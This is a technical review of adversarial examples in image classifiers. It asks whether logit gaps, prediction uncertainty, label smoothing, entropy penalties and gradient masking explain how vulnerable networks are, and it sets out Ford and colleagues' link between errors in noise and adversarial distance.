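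$$\text{share fooled} = \int_0^{\varepsilon} p(m)\,dm \approx p(0)\,\varepsilon$$

This requires only that $p(0)$ be finite and above zero, meaning that some images lie close to the boundary but don't pile up on it. Similarly, doubling a small distance from a country's border roughly doubles the number of homes within that distance, regardless of why the border is where it is.

Linearity, high dimension, overfitting and fragile features are all compatible with an exponent of 1. They are proposed explanations for the size of $p(0)$, which becomes the constant $A$ in the power law.

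The painted globe shows how dimension can affect $A$ without changing the exponent. One hemisphere is red. On an ordinary globe, the points outside the red hemisphere but within 0.01 radii of it make up 0.5% of the surface, and those within 0.02 radii make up 1%. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, the figures are about 9% and 17%. Doubling the distance roughly doubles the share in both cases, so the exponent is about 1 in both, but the share is about 18 times as large in 500 dimensions. Finding the same exponent for small and large images therefore does not rule out dimension as a cause.

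Gradients can have the same effect. Two classifiers can have the same density of images near a zero gap, say 2% per logit unit, while an attack closes the gap at 0.5 logit units per grey level in one and 50 in the other. The error is the density times the closing rate times $\varepsilon$, so for the same small $\varepsilon$ it is 100 times larger in the second classifier.

| $\ell_\infty$ perturbation size (0–255 scale) | Adversarial error, gentle network | Adversarial error, steep network |
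|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.02 | 0.02% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 10% |

On logarithmic axes, these results form two parallel lines with a slope of 1, so the two networks have the same exponent even though the steep one is a hundred times as vulnerable.

Dividing the steep network's logits by 100 changes neither its labels nor its input margins. But its gaps now close at 0.5 units per grey level, as in the gentle network, and gaps near zero are a hundred times as dense. A researcher comparing the rescaled network with the gentle one would blame near-ties, but would blame steep gradients if comparing the original. Both versions have the same decision boundaries, so there is no right choice between these diagnoses until something fixes the scale of the logits.

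The exponent does carry some information. A classifier that kept every image far from its boundary would make no errors until $\varepsilon$ reached that distance. Tanay and Griffin's classifier of half-black and half-white images behaves this way up to an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale. If the density of margins near zero were proportional to their size, the exponent would be 2. The measured value of 1.3 for PGD on MNIST corresponds to a density that grows as $m^{0.3}$, so it changes only fourfold over a hundredfold range of distances. Training thus leaves images close to the boundary in all these networks, but this regularity is consistent with each of the explanations.

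### Ranking images within one network

The objection about scale doesn't apply within a single network, because the network uses the same logit scale for all its images. The gap might still identify the images that are easiest to attack.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if its input margins and its logit gaps put any two images in the same order:

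$$m(x_1) \le m(x_2) \iff \Delta_{12}(x_1) \le \Delta_{12}(x_2)$$

They prove that a threshold on the gap can replace an attack exactly when the network is margin-consistent. In such a network, for every perturbation size, some threshold perfectly separates the images that a perturbation of that size can flip from those it can't. If two images break margin consistency, the one with the smaller input margin has the larger gap. At a perturbation size between their input margins, only that image can be flipped, so no threshold can sort the pair correctly.

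To see how closely real networks meet this condition, they examined 32 robustly trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. They estimated the $\ell_\infty$ input margin of each of 10,000 test images with FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. To check these estimates, they compared the share of correctly labelled images with a margin above 8/255 with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

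They then computed Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.86 in 30 of the 32 networks, so the two measures agreed on the order of 84% to 93% of pairs. For attacks of size 8/255, a randomly chosen vulnerable image had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen robust one 93% to 98% of the time.

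Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that this happens when the layers before the output preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that cross the boundary. This resembles the mean-field approximation, in which gaps close at the same rate for every image. If that were exactly true, the correlation would be 1. The high correlations therefore support this step of the 2017 derivation, at least for robust networks.

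The two exceptions were CIFAR-10 networks trained with methods that try to enlarge the input margin directly. Their correlations were 0.28 and 0.43, so the gap ordered only 64% and 72% of pairs correctly. The network with a correlation of 0.43 had a robust accuracy of 63.9% at 8/255, the third highest of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks. The least robust of the 19, at 36.9%, had a correlation of 0.75. A network can therefore be more robust than most while its gaps are a poor guide to which images are vulnerable, and a less robust network's gaps can be a better guide.

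For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 training images to estimate the input margin from the last hidden layer. Its estimates correlated with the measured margins at 0.57 and 0.62. The hidden layer therefore contained information about distance to the boundary that the logit gap did not capture.

The same experiments show how much the scale of the gap varies between networks that people use. Catching 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 required a gap threshold of 1.69 in one CIFAR-10 network and 11.04 in another. An image with a gap of 5 would be classed as safe in the first network, which had a robust accuracy of 61.0%, and as vulnerable in the second, which had 36.9%. Comparisons with standard networks are even more misleading, because adversarial training shrinks the average gap while making a network harder to fool.

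Ngnawé and colleagues did not test standard networks, because nearly all of a fragile network's images lie so close to the boundary that ranking their margins may mean little. For such networks, the main evidence is the strong correlation that Cubuk and colleagues found on MNIST. But a mathematical model by Seguin and colleagues predicts that attacks shift large gaps more than small ones. The closing rate would then rise with the gap, and the gap would rank margins less reliably.

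Even a perfect ranking would show only which images are most vulnerable to attack, not how vulnerable the network is overall. If every gradient in the network became a hundred times smaller and the logit gaps stayed the same, all the input margins would become about a hundred times larger, but the order of the images would not change.

### Small changes that no attacker chose

The case that the logit gap matters is strongest when no one chooses the direction of the perturbation. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild alterations to test images: a 2-degree rotation, small changes in brightness and in contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. They asked whether a prediction's stability under these alterations helps detect errors once the network's confidence on the original image is known.

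They first prove that an alteration can flip the label only if

$$\Delta_{12}(x) \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert z(x') - z(x) \rVert_2$$

where $x'$ is the altered image. The most economical way to close a gap is to lower the top logit by half the gap and raise the rival by the other half. That shift has a length of $\Delta_{12}/\sqrt{2}$, and no shorter one is enough.

A flip depends on the gap and on how far the logits move. To separate the two, Kalita and Singh grouped images with similar gaps and tested whether the logits moved further for wrong predictions than for right ones. In 84 runs, they used pretrained networks and trained only a new output layer. They measured how well a score detected errors by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct prediction above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The size of the movement had an AUROC of only 0.515. In the convolutional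 networks, it was also almost uncorrelated with the gap. The images that flipped were mostly those with small gaps, which could already be identified from the original output. A score built from the six alterations detected errors less well than plain confidence did (0.819 against 0.876 in convolutional networks) and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

The inequality also yields a guarantee for a new image from its gap alone. The researchers measured how far the alterations moved the logits on 1,000 unlabelled images, set a threshold from the largest movements, and certified any new image whose gap exceeded it. They allowed at most 5% of all images to be certified and then flip, and the worst of the 84 runs reached 0.3%. But the share of images certified ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, another set of ten-class photographs. A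 gap became informative only after they had measured how far that network's logits typically move.

For mild, untargeted changes, treating all images' logits as moving equally far is a reasonable approximation, so the gap mostly determines whether the prediction changes. An attacker chooses the direction in which the logits move fastest, so whether an attack succeeds also depends on the gradients.

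### Images with large gaps

At the perturbation sizes that most experiments use, attacks on ordinary networks succeed whether or not the logit gap is small. Kalita and Singh's 20-step PGD attack on four standard CIFAR-10 networks succeeded on 98% of images at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 4/255 and on 100% at 8/255. Seguin and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 networks labelled 94.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but none under attack, and accuracy under attack was also zero on CIFAR-100.

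A rough calculation shows that most of those images were not near-ties in any ordinary sense. If the gap is below 1, the top class has a probability of at most 73%, however many classes there are. If the network is well calibrated, so that predictions made with 73% confidence are right 73% of the time, it must be wrong on at least 27% of the images with gaps below 1. A network that is wrong on 5.5% of all images can therefore have gaps that small on at most 5.5/27 of them, or about a fifth. An overconfident network would have even fewer. Yet the attack also fooled the network on the other four-fifths.

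Steep gradients can account for these errors. If the gradient difference has an $\ell_1$ norm of 2,000, an image with a logit gap of 10 has an estimated margin of only 0.005 on the 0–1 scale, or about 1.3 grey levels. A change that small is enough to reverse the label, even though the network is almost completely certain of it.

Cubuk and colleagues did not claim that their power law holds for perturbations this large. An attack of size 8 on the 0–255 scale is 40 times the limit they gave for ImageNet and 8 times the largest size at which the law held for their CIFAR-10 network. The uncertainty account therefore describes how errors begin to appear as $\varepsilon$ grows from zero, but it does not explain the most important observation, that a perturbation can make a network misclassify nearly every image while still being hard to see.

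### Confidence after an attack

Even if a network fails because it is uncertain, whether its output on an attacked image looks uncertain depends mainly on where the attack stops. FAB searches for the nearest point with a different label, so its adversarial images lie almost on the boundary. In the network with the threshold of 11.04, 99% of them had a logit gap below 0.06.

PGD normally keeps raising the loss after the label changes, until it has used all its steps. Kalita and Singh tested 14 standard CIFAR-10 networks with 10-step PGD and measured how well high confidence distinguished clean images from attacked ones. The AUROC was 0.370 at a perturbation size of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At 8/255, a network was therefore more confident about a random attacked image than about a random clean one roughly 98% of the time.

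CLIP behaves similarly under much smaller perturbations. Lu and colleagues attacked it on 16 datasets at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 1/255, using PGD, AutoAttack and a third strong attack, each with 100 steps. Average accuracy fell from 64% to less than 6%. On most datasets, prediction entropy also fell, so the network became more certain as it became less accurate. Lu and colleagues point out that a reliable measure of uncertainty should rise as inputs become harder.

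This can happen because the wrong class keeps gaining after it has overtaken the right one. If it gains at a constant rate and the input margin is $m$, its lead at size $\varepsilon$ is

$$\Delta_{12}\,\frac{\varepsilon - m}{m}$$

where $\Delta_{12}$ is the gap on the original image. The wrong class's lead exceeds the right class's original lead as soon as $\varepsilon$ is more than twice $m$. On this estimate, CLIP would be more certain after an attack of one grey level on any image whose input margin was less than half a grey level. The estimate ignores the curvature of the logits and the effect of other classes on entropy, but it shows that confident errors are compatible with the picture of one logit overtaking another. They are much harder to reconcile with the idea that the network errs because it is undecided.

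Attacked images also break the ranking rule within a single network. At 2/255, confidence was worse than chance at telling attacked images from clean ones, but stability under the six mild alterations separated them with an AUROC of 0.83. The attacked images had high confidence but fragile labels. When Kalita and Singh made the attack also favour stable errors, its success rate at 4/255 fell from 98% to 6% at the strongest setting, though they tried only one attack of this kind. Ngnawé and colleagues measured margin consistency only on ordinary test images and left other inputs for later work. An attacked image can have a large logit gap and still change label under a light blur or a little noise, because its logits move far in response to small changes in the pixels.

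## What happens when networks are made more or less certain

If adversarial examples arise because the top two classes nearly tie on many inputs, training a network to avoid near-ties should make it more robust. Cubuk and colleagues tried this in their 2017 paper by penalising uncertain predictions, and accuracy under attack rose. Other researchers penalised confident predictions, and accuracy under attack also rose. Neither greater nor lower certainty can therefore explain both results.

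### Training networks to be more certain

The entropy of a prediction is $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. With ten classes it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 2.3, when every class has a tenth. Cubuk and colleagues added it to the ordinary training loss:

$$\text{new loss} = \text{old loss} + \lambda H(p)$$

The experiments used $\lambda = 4.5$ on MNIST and 3.0 on CIFAR-10. The penalty is smaller when the network puts nearly all the probability on one class, and the ordinary loss is smaller when that class is the correct one.

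On MNIST, the penalty widened the logit gaps and made near-ties rarer, but it did not change the exponent of the gap density near zero. It improved accuracy under a one-step attack towards the least likely class, both with and without adversarial training. One network, which ignored the arrangement of pixels, lost 0.8 percentage points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the penalty also made a wide ResNet more robust to this attack, while clean accuracy stayed at 94%. The CIFAR-10 evidence comes only from this attack.

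The penalty did not significantly improve resistance to black-box attacks, so Cubuk and colleagues turned to network design instead. A black-box attack doesn't use the target's gradients, so its success depends only on where the target's decision boundaries lie. If the penalty had moved the boundaries away from the images, black-box attacks should have become weaker too. A network can also lower its entropy just by enlarging all its logits, which moves no boundary. The team measured the wider gaps but did not report what happened to the gradients.

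### Training networks to be less certain

Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class a probability of $1 - \alpha + \alpha/N$ and every other class $\alpha/N$, where $N$ is the number of classes and $\alpha$ is the smoothing strength. Entropy maximisation subtracts $\lambda H(p)$ from the loss, so it is Cubuk and colleagues' penalty with the sign reversed. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced a third method, logit squeezing, which penalises large logits directly.

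These methods can train networks to be very uncertain. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, used $\alpha = 0.74$ on CIFAR-10, which sets a target of 33.4% for the correct class and 7.4% for each of the others. The ideal logit gap is then $\ln(33.4/7.4)$, or 1.5. For entropy maximisation they used $\lambda = 2$, which gives almost the same optimum. Ordinary cross-entropy has no ideal gap, because a wider gap always lowers the loss on a correctly labelled image.

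Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, show that label smoothing is a penalty on logit gaps. If the probability $\alpha$ is spread over the wrong classes only, the smoothed loss equals

$$\text{old loss} + \alpha\left(z_y - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq y} z_j\right)$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class. In one of their variants, all of $\alpha$ goes to the strongest wrong class. For a correctly labelled image, the term in brackets is then exactly $\Delta_{12}$, the quantity that Cubuk and colleagues tried to increase. Goibert and Dohmatob nevertheless found that smoothing generally improved robustness to FGSM, DeepFool and two other attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

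Even slight label smoothing can make a one-step attack much less effective. In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, Summers and Dinneen (2019) moved 1% of the target probability to the wrong classes of CIFAR-10. Accuracy under FGSM, at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, rose from 6.1% to 38.3%. Matching the smoothed targets still required a logit gap of 6.8, so training still pushed the network toward near-certainty. Accuracy under PGD rose much more gradually with the amount of smoothing, which suggests that much of the gain under FGSM came from disrupting its single step.

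### How gradient masking inflates robustness

Gradient masking hides nearby errors from an attack. It can occur when the gradient at the image is nearly zero or points towards a small local peak in the loss. Comparing white-box with black-box attacks can reveal it. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including submitting images built against another network, so a well-run white-box attack should cause at least as many errors. If the black-box attack causes more, the white-box attack has missed some.

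Athalye and colleagues list this among several warning signs of masked gradients. Others include a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, and random search that finds errors where gradient attacks find none. Of the nine defences they examined from a leading 2018 conference, seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

Jin and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of $\ell_\infty$ size 8/255. They used a standard network to generate the black-box images for the first three rows of the table and an adversarially trained one for the rest.

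| Training | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD, 10 steps | White-box PGD, 40 steps | Black-box PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 0% | 0% | 7.6% |
| Entropy maximisation | 94.7% | 37.5% | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Label smoothing | 95.2% | 46.1% | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| Adversarial training | 86.5% | 48.9% | 43.0% | 63.9% |
| Adversarial training and entropy maximisation | 87.9% | 53.9% | 46.0% | 65.8% |
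| Adversarial training and label smoothing | 88.3% | 53.2% | 44.8% | 65.8% |

Against a ten-step white-box attack, entropy maximisation and label smoothing seem to give nearly as much robustness as adversarial training, without reducing clean accuracy. But adversarial images made using another network fooled these networks far more often than the ten-step attack did. Each step was a tenth of the permitted size, so a pixel could reach the limit only if it moved in the same direction at nearly every step. With 40 steps, the attack could make up for early moves in the wrong direction, and most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

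Jin and colleagues confirmed the masking by trying 10,000 random perturbations on each image that had withstood the gradient attack. The perturbations fooled the network on about 6% of these images after entropy maximisation and 15% after label smoothing. The same search found no errors for the adversarially trained networks, with or without entropy maximisation.

Summers and Dinneen saw a similar collapse with their label-smoothed CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy fell from 34.4% under 20 steps of PGD to 7.2% under 1,000 steps. An attack that uses no gradients reduced its accuracy to 8.9%. For an adversarially trained network, going from 20 to 1,000 steps changed accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

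Logit squeezing did no better when Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) retested it in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained their networks on images with added Gaussian noise, as Kannan and colleagues had done. On MNIST, with perturbations of $\ell_\infty$ size 76.5 on the 0–255 scale, a default PGD attack left the squeezed network with 70.6% accuracy. They then tuned the step size, took 200 steps and started from 10,000 random points around each image, which reduced accuracy to 5.0%. An adversarially trained network kept 88.0% under the same attack. On CIFAR-10 at size 16, a stronger attack cut the squeezed network's accuracy from 27.0% to 1.7%. Plots of the loss around test images showed many local peaks where an attack could get stuck.

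### The logit gap and the gradient gap

Adversarial training does make networks more robust, so its effect on the logits is a better guide to what matters for robustness. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect. The usual estimate of the $\ell_\infty$ input margin is the logit gap divided by the gradient gap. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this estimate predicted that 55.0% of images would withstand a one-step attack of size 8/255, and 56.2% did. The estimate was less accurate on MNIST, where the perturbations are larger.

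According to the formula, training can make a network robust by widening the logit gap, shrinking the gradients, or aligning the gradients of different classes so that a perturbation raises or lowers their logits together. Like Seguin and colleagues, Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrinks the logit gap. But the gradient gap shrank far more in their measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the margin grew. They attribute the smaller logit gap to the cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The network makes more mistakes on attacked images, so lower confidence reduces the loss.

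Shafahi and colleagues then asked whether shrinking the logit gap directly would shrink the gradients too. Label smoothing alone did shrink the gradients, but it shrank the logit gap by at least as much, and robustness fell slightly. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images as well made the networks more robust. On MNIST, with 40 steps of PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, accuracy was 0% with smoothing alone, about 12% with noise alone and 76.8% with both. They suggest that the noise spreads the small gradients beyond the training images to the surrounding points that an attack visits.

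Some of this success is probably gradient masking. Shafahi and colleagues' squeezed MNIST network kept 72.4% accuracy under a similar default attack, but Mosbach and colleagues had already brought a network with nearly the same settings down to 5.0%. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to dismiss. A network with much stronger squeezing kept 49.7% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at size 8/255 and 40.9% under 1,000 steps. Shafahi and colleagues also checked that a perturbation of unlimited size reduced its accuracy to zero. But passing such checks doesn't rule out masking, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Shafahi and colleagues themselves report that the network was less robust than an adversarially trained one under the strongest attacks.

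Jin and colleagues' measurements show how a network can have small gradients and still be fragile. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they measured how far the correct class scored above the highest-scoring other class, and the norm of the Jacobian (the fastest rate at which the logits can change per unit of $\ell_2$ distance). They also measured how far the logits departed from a linear prediction between the original image and the attacked one. A departure of 5 means the prediction's error was five times as large as the predicted change.

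| Training | Average lead | Average Jacobian norm | Average of lead divided by norm | Departure from straight line | Accuracy under 20-step PGD, $\ell_2$ size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.6 | 72.3 | 0.19 | 4.4 | 0.3% |
| Entropy maximisation | 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.81 | 52.5 | 16.6% |
| Adversarial training | 6.1 | 10.7 | 0.64 | 4.6 | 59.1% |
| Adversarial training and entropy maximisation | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.99 | 5.4 | 61.4% |

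A network trained only with entropy maximisation labelled 16.6% of attacked images correctly, compared with 59.1% for an adversarially trained network, even though its ratio of lead to slope, used as an estimate of how hard a network is to fool, was more than four times as high. The entropy-maximised network's logits are nearly flat at the image but change steeply a short distance away, so the slope at the image is a poor guide to the input margin. The adversarially trained network's lower ratio describes how its logits behave around the image much better.

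The average lead is largest in the most fragile network and smallest in the most robust one, so certainty was not what the successful interventions had in common. Networks became more robust when the rate of change stayed low relative to the logit gap over the whole distance that an attack can cover.

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) separated the effects of small logits and small slopes more directly in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*. They passed the logits through a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function whose output stays between fixed limits, before the softmax. This kept the final logits small, but the networks were still vulnerable when the values entering the function were large. The researchers inferred that rescaling the logits doesn't help either, as the scaling argument implies. They then designed a function that peaks at a finite input,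 so that training would not keep increasing the incoming values, and this improved robustness.

### Combining uncertainty with adversarial training

The same penalties have a more lasting effect when added to adversarial training. In Jin and colleagues' tests with perturbations of 8/255, entropy maximisation raised accuracy under 40-step PGD from 43.0% to 46.0% and clean accuracy by 1.4 points. At 16/255, twice the size used in training, accuracy under attack rose from 10.3% to 19.6%. The gain at 8/255 shrank to 0.9 points when the attack maximised a different loss, but the gain at 16/255 was still about 7 points under both that attack and one designed for this defence.

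A likely reason is that the two methods constrain different parts of the logits' behaviour. A network trained only on clean images can satisfy an uncertainty penalty by becoming flat at those images and steep just beyond them. Adversarial training also penalises errors at the points an attack reaches, so steep slopes there do little to lower the loss. The penalty can then reduce the remaining slopes without making the logits much less linear, as the last row of the table shows.

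Summers and Dinneen reached a similar result by combining adversarial training with label smoothing, blended pairs of training images, and a loss term that keeps the logits of clean and attacked images similar. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 45.3% to 51.0%. Accuracy under the gradient-free attack rose only from 45.4% to 47.9%, so more than half of the gain under PGD probably came from gradient masking. Clean accuracy fell from 75.8% to 68.5%.

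Training a network to be equally uncertain about every image may also be too crude. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that ordinary label smoothing doesn't adequately control how networks learn from difficult images during adversarial training. It proposes smoothing each image's label in proportion to its difficulty, which trains the network to be less confident on harder images.

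Distillation, in which one network learns to copy another's outputs, gives further evidence that the pattern of certainty matters more than its overall level. Seguin and colleagues trained ordinary networks to copy the logits of an adversarially trained network, using only clean CIFAR-10 images, and the copies acquired some robustness. The copies lost some or all of this robustness when the researchers altered the logits of the lower-ranked classes, for instance by shuffling them. The researchers also ranked the images of each class by how confident a network was about them. The rankings from two adversarially trained networks differed widely for about 1.1% of images, compared with 11.8% for an adversarially trained and a standard network. The adversarially trained networks were more confident about objects on plain backgrounds.

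### Classifiers trained by trial and error

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) changed the training method instead of adding a penalty. They had a network guess a label for each image and rewarded it for correct guesses. Half of the guesses were random, to make the network explore. Under attack, networks trained this way had higher prediction entropy than ordinary ones, whether their predictions were right or wrong.

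On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained in this way kept 56% accuracy under 250 steps of white-box PGD, compared with 5% for an ordinary network of the same design. The $\ell_2$ limit was 7 on the 0–1 scale, equivalent to changing every value by about 32 of 255 grey levels. Clean accuracy was only about 2 points lower. The advantage almost vanished under AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adapts its step size (16.7% against 15.4%), and under an attack that makes random changes to square patches (12.0% against 11.6%). Adversarial images built on the ordinary network reduced the new network's accuracy to 8.3%, far below the 56% it kept under white-box PGD.

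Zou and colleagues traced the failure of PGD to the gradients. In the ordinary network, successive attack steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In the network trained by trial and error, the similarity was about −0.2, so each step tended to undo part of the one before. Its gradients were also smaller during the attack. Zou and colleagues therefore treat the high entropy as a result of the attack's slow progress, because the probabilities stay spread out when a wrong class gains only a little on the correct one. In Cubuk and colleagues' account, cause and effect are the other way round, and the network's uncertainty makes the attack succeed.

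Combining the method with adversarial training again produced gains that held up under stronger attacks. Compared with adversarial training alone, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 36.3% under AutoAttack's version of PGD and from 19.6% to 32.4% under the square-patch attack. Some masking remained, since the combined network kept 48.6% accuracy under ordinary white-box PGD but only 22.6% on images built on the conventionally trained adversarial network.

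### Searching for a more robust design

After the entropy penalty failed against black-box attacks, Cubuk and colleagues looked for designs that are robust to begin with. They used neural architecture search, in which one program proposes network designs and learns from how well they perform. They trained each candidate for 10 epochs on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, adversarially perturbing half of each batch, and scored it by its accuracy under FGSM at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 8 on the 0–255 scale.

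The first search produced 9,360 candidates. Accuracy under attack rose strongly with clean accuracy but only weakly with the number of parameters. Kurakin and colleagues and Mądry and colleagues had found that larger networks were more robust, and Cubuk and colleagues suggested that this was because they were also more accurate. But high clean accuracy did not guarantee robustness. Among candidates with clean accuracy above 85%, accuracy under attack varied by up to 22 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

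A second search used PGD images in training. The winning design, enlarged and fully trained, reached 93.2% accuracy on clean images and 50.1% under PGD at size 8, compared with 87.3% and 50.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. It also did better against black-box PGD, at 75.0% compared with 64.2%. It had 3.5 million parameters, fewer than the 4.9 million of a design that the same method had produced when optimizing for clean accuracy alone.

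The 50.1% figure may be too high, since Shafahi and colleagues measured only 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network under 20 steps of PGD. Later networks have scored well above both, including the one with 71% robust accuracy in Salvatore and colleagues' 2026 tests.

The search shows that design affects robustness, but not that the best design works by making the network more certain. Cubuk and colleagues did not report the winning network's logit gaps or gradients, so the network may have had a larger gap between the top two classes, or one that closed more slowly as the perturbation grew.

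## Are adversarial examples ordinary errors that lie close by?

Even when no one attacks them, image classifiers mislabel a few clean photographs and many more noisy or blurred ones. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that attackers find the nearest of these errors, so adversarial examples need no separate explanation. Ekin Cubuk, one of its four authors, had led the 2017 paper that attributed adversarial examples to prediction uncertainty.

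The argument concerns the error set, which is all the points of input space that the classifier labels wrongly. The distance from an image to this set determines how easily an attacker can succeed. The error rate in noise is the share of the image's noisy copies that fall inside the set. Under one simple assumption, this distance and error rate determine each other.

### From the error rate in noise to the nearest error

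Assume that the decision boundary near an image is flat, so that the error set is a half-space: everything beyond a flat wall at distance $D$. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the image's $n$ values. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall matters. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however large $n$ is. The classifier errs when this number exceeds $D$, so its error rate is $\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

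$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Suppose that a classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies of an image when $\sigma = 0.1$ on the 0–1 pixel scale. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$, the nearest error is at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy is much farther away, at $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. A 1% error rate at that distance therefore implies an error 24 times closer. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

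Dividing the two distances brings three of the older explanations together:

$$\frac{\text{distance to nearest error}}{\text{typical length of the noise}} = \frac{-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Linearity makes the boundary flat, the $\sqrt{n}$ comes from the high dimension, and $\mu$ comes from the remaining errors. The right-hand side is the same as in the two-sphere limit, so cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million again only roughly doubles the ratio.

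The formula also connects with the logit gap. If the difference between the top two logits is linear in the input, noise changes it by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2\rVert_2$. An error occurs when this change closes the gap, so

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu) = \frac{\Delta_{12}}{\lVert\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2\rVert_2}$$

The right-hand side is the usual estimate of the input margin. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes neither side, so the error rate in noise does not have the scale problem that makes the raw gap misleading.

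But the same equation limits what "consequence" can mean in the paper's title. For a flat boundary, the error rate in noise and the input margin both measure the distance from the image to the boundary, so neither explains the other. Ford and colleagues' argument removes the need for a cause that produces only adversarial examples, though it doesn't explain why the boundary is so close to the image.

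### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Real decision boundaries are not exactly flat. For noisy images, however, a classical theorem gives a limit that holds for an error set of any shape. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image fall in the error set $E$, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that

$$P\big(\text{distance to } E \le \varepsilon\big) \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \varepsilon/\sigma\big)$$

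where the probability is over noisy copies. At the median distance $\varepsilon^*$, the left side is one half, so $\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \varepsilon^*/\sigma$ can be at most zero. Hence, for any error rate below one half,

$$\varepsilon^* \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

with equality when the error set is a half-space. A flat boundary is therefore the best case. If a classifier of any design mislabels 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of those copies are within 0.23 of an error. Robustness for noisy images can require extraordinary accuracy. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with $\sigma = 0.6$, errors must be rarer than one in $10^{15}$ before the typical distance can exceed 5.

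The theorem applies to noisy copies of an image but not to the clean image itself. A classifier could be correct everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. It would mislabel about 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, the same as the classifier with the flat boundary, but its nearest error would be 5.71 from the clean image instead of 0.23. Only measurement can show which of these classifiers real networks resemble more closely.

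### Measurements on real networks

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error within an $\ell_2$ distance of 1. If the boundary is flat, the distance to the nearest error should be 2.33 times the noise level. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came close to this ratio, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy images.

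An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the formula. Its errors were farther from the clean images than predicted, which is possible only if the boundary is not flat. Noise training and adversarial training each raised both the tolerable noise level and the distance to the errors, but noise training raised the noise level more and adversarial training raised the distance more. When the team started the attacks from noisy images instead, all five networks came close to the isoperimetric limit. In that test, the adversarially trained network's advantage came mainly from making fewer errors in noise.

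When there are many classes, the formula applies to each wrong class separately, because each has its own boundary and error rate. In a test on one photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle" at $\sigma = 0.08$. The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.25, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.19. But an attack free to choose any class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the indri boundary were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would be labelled "indri".

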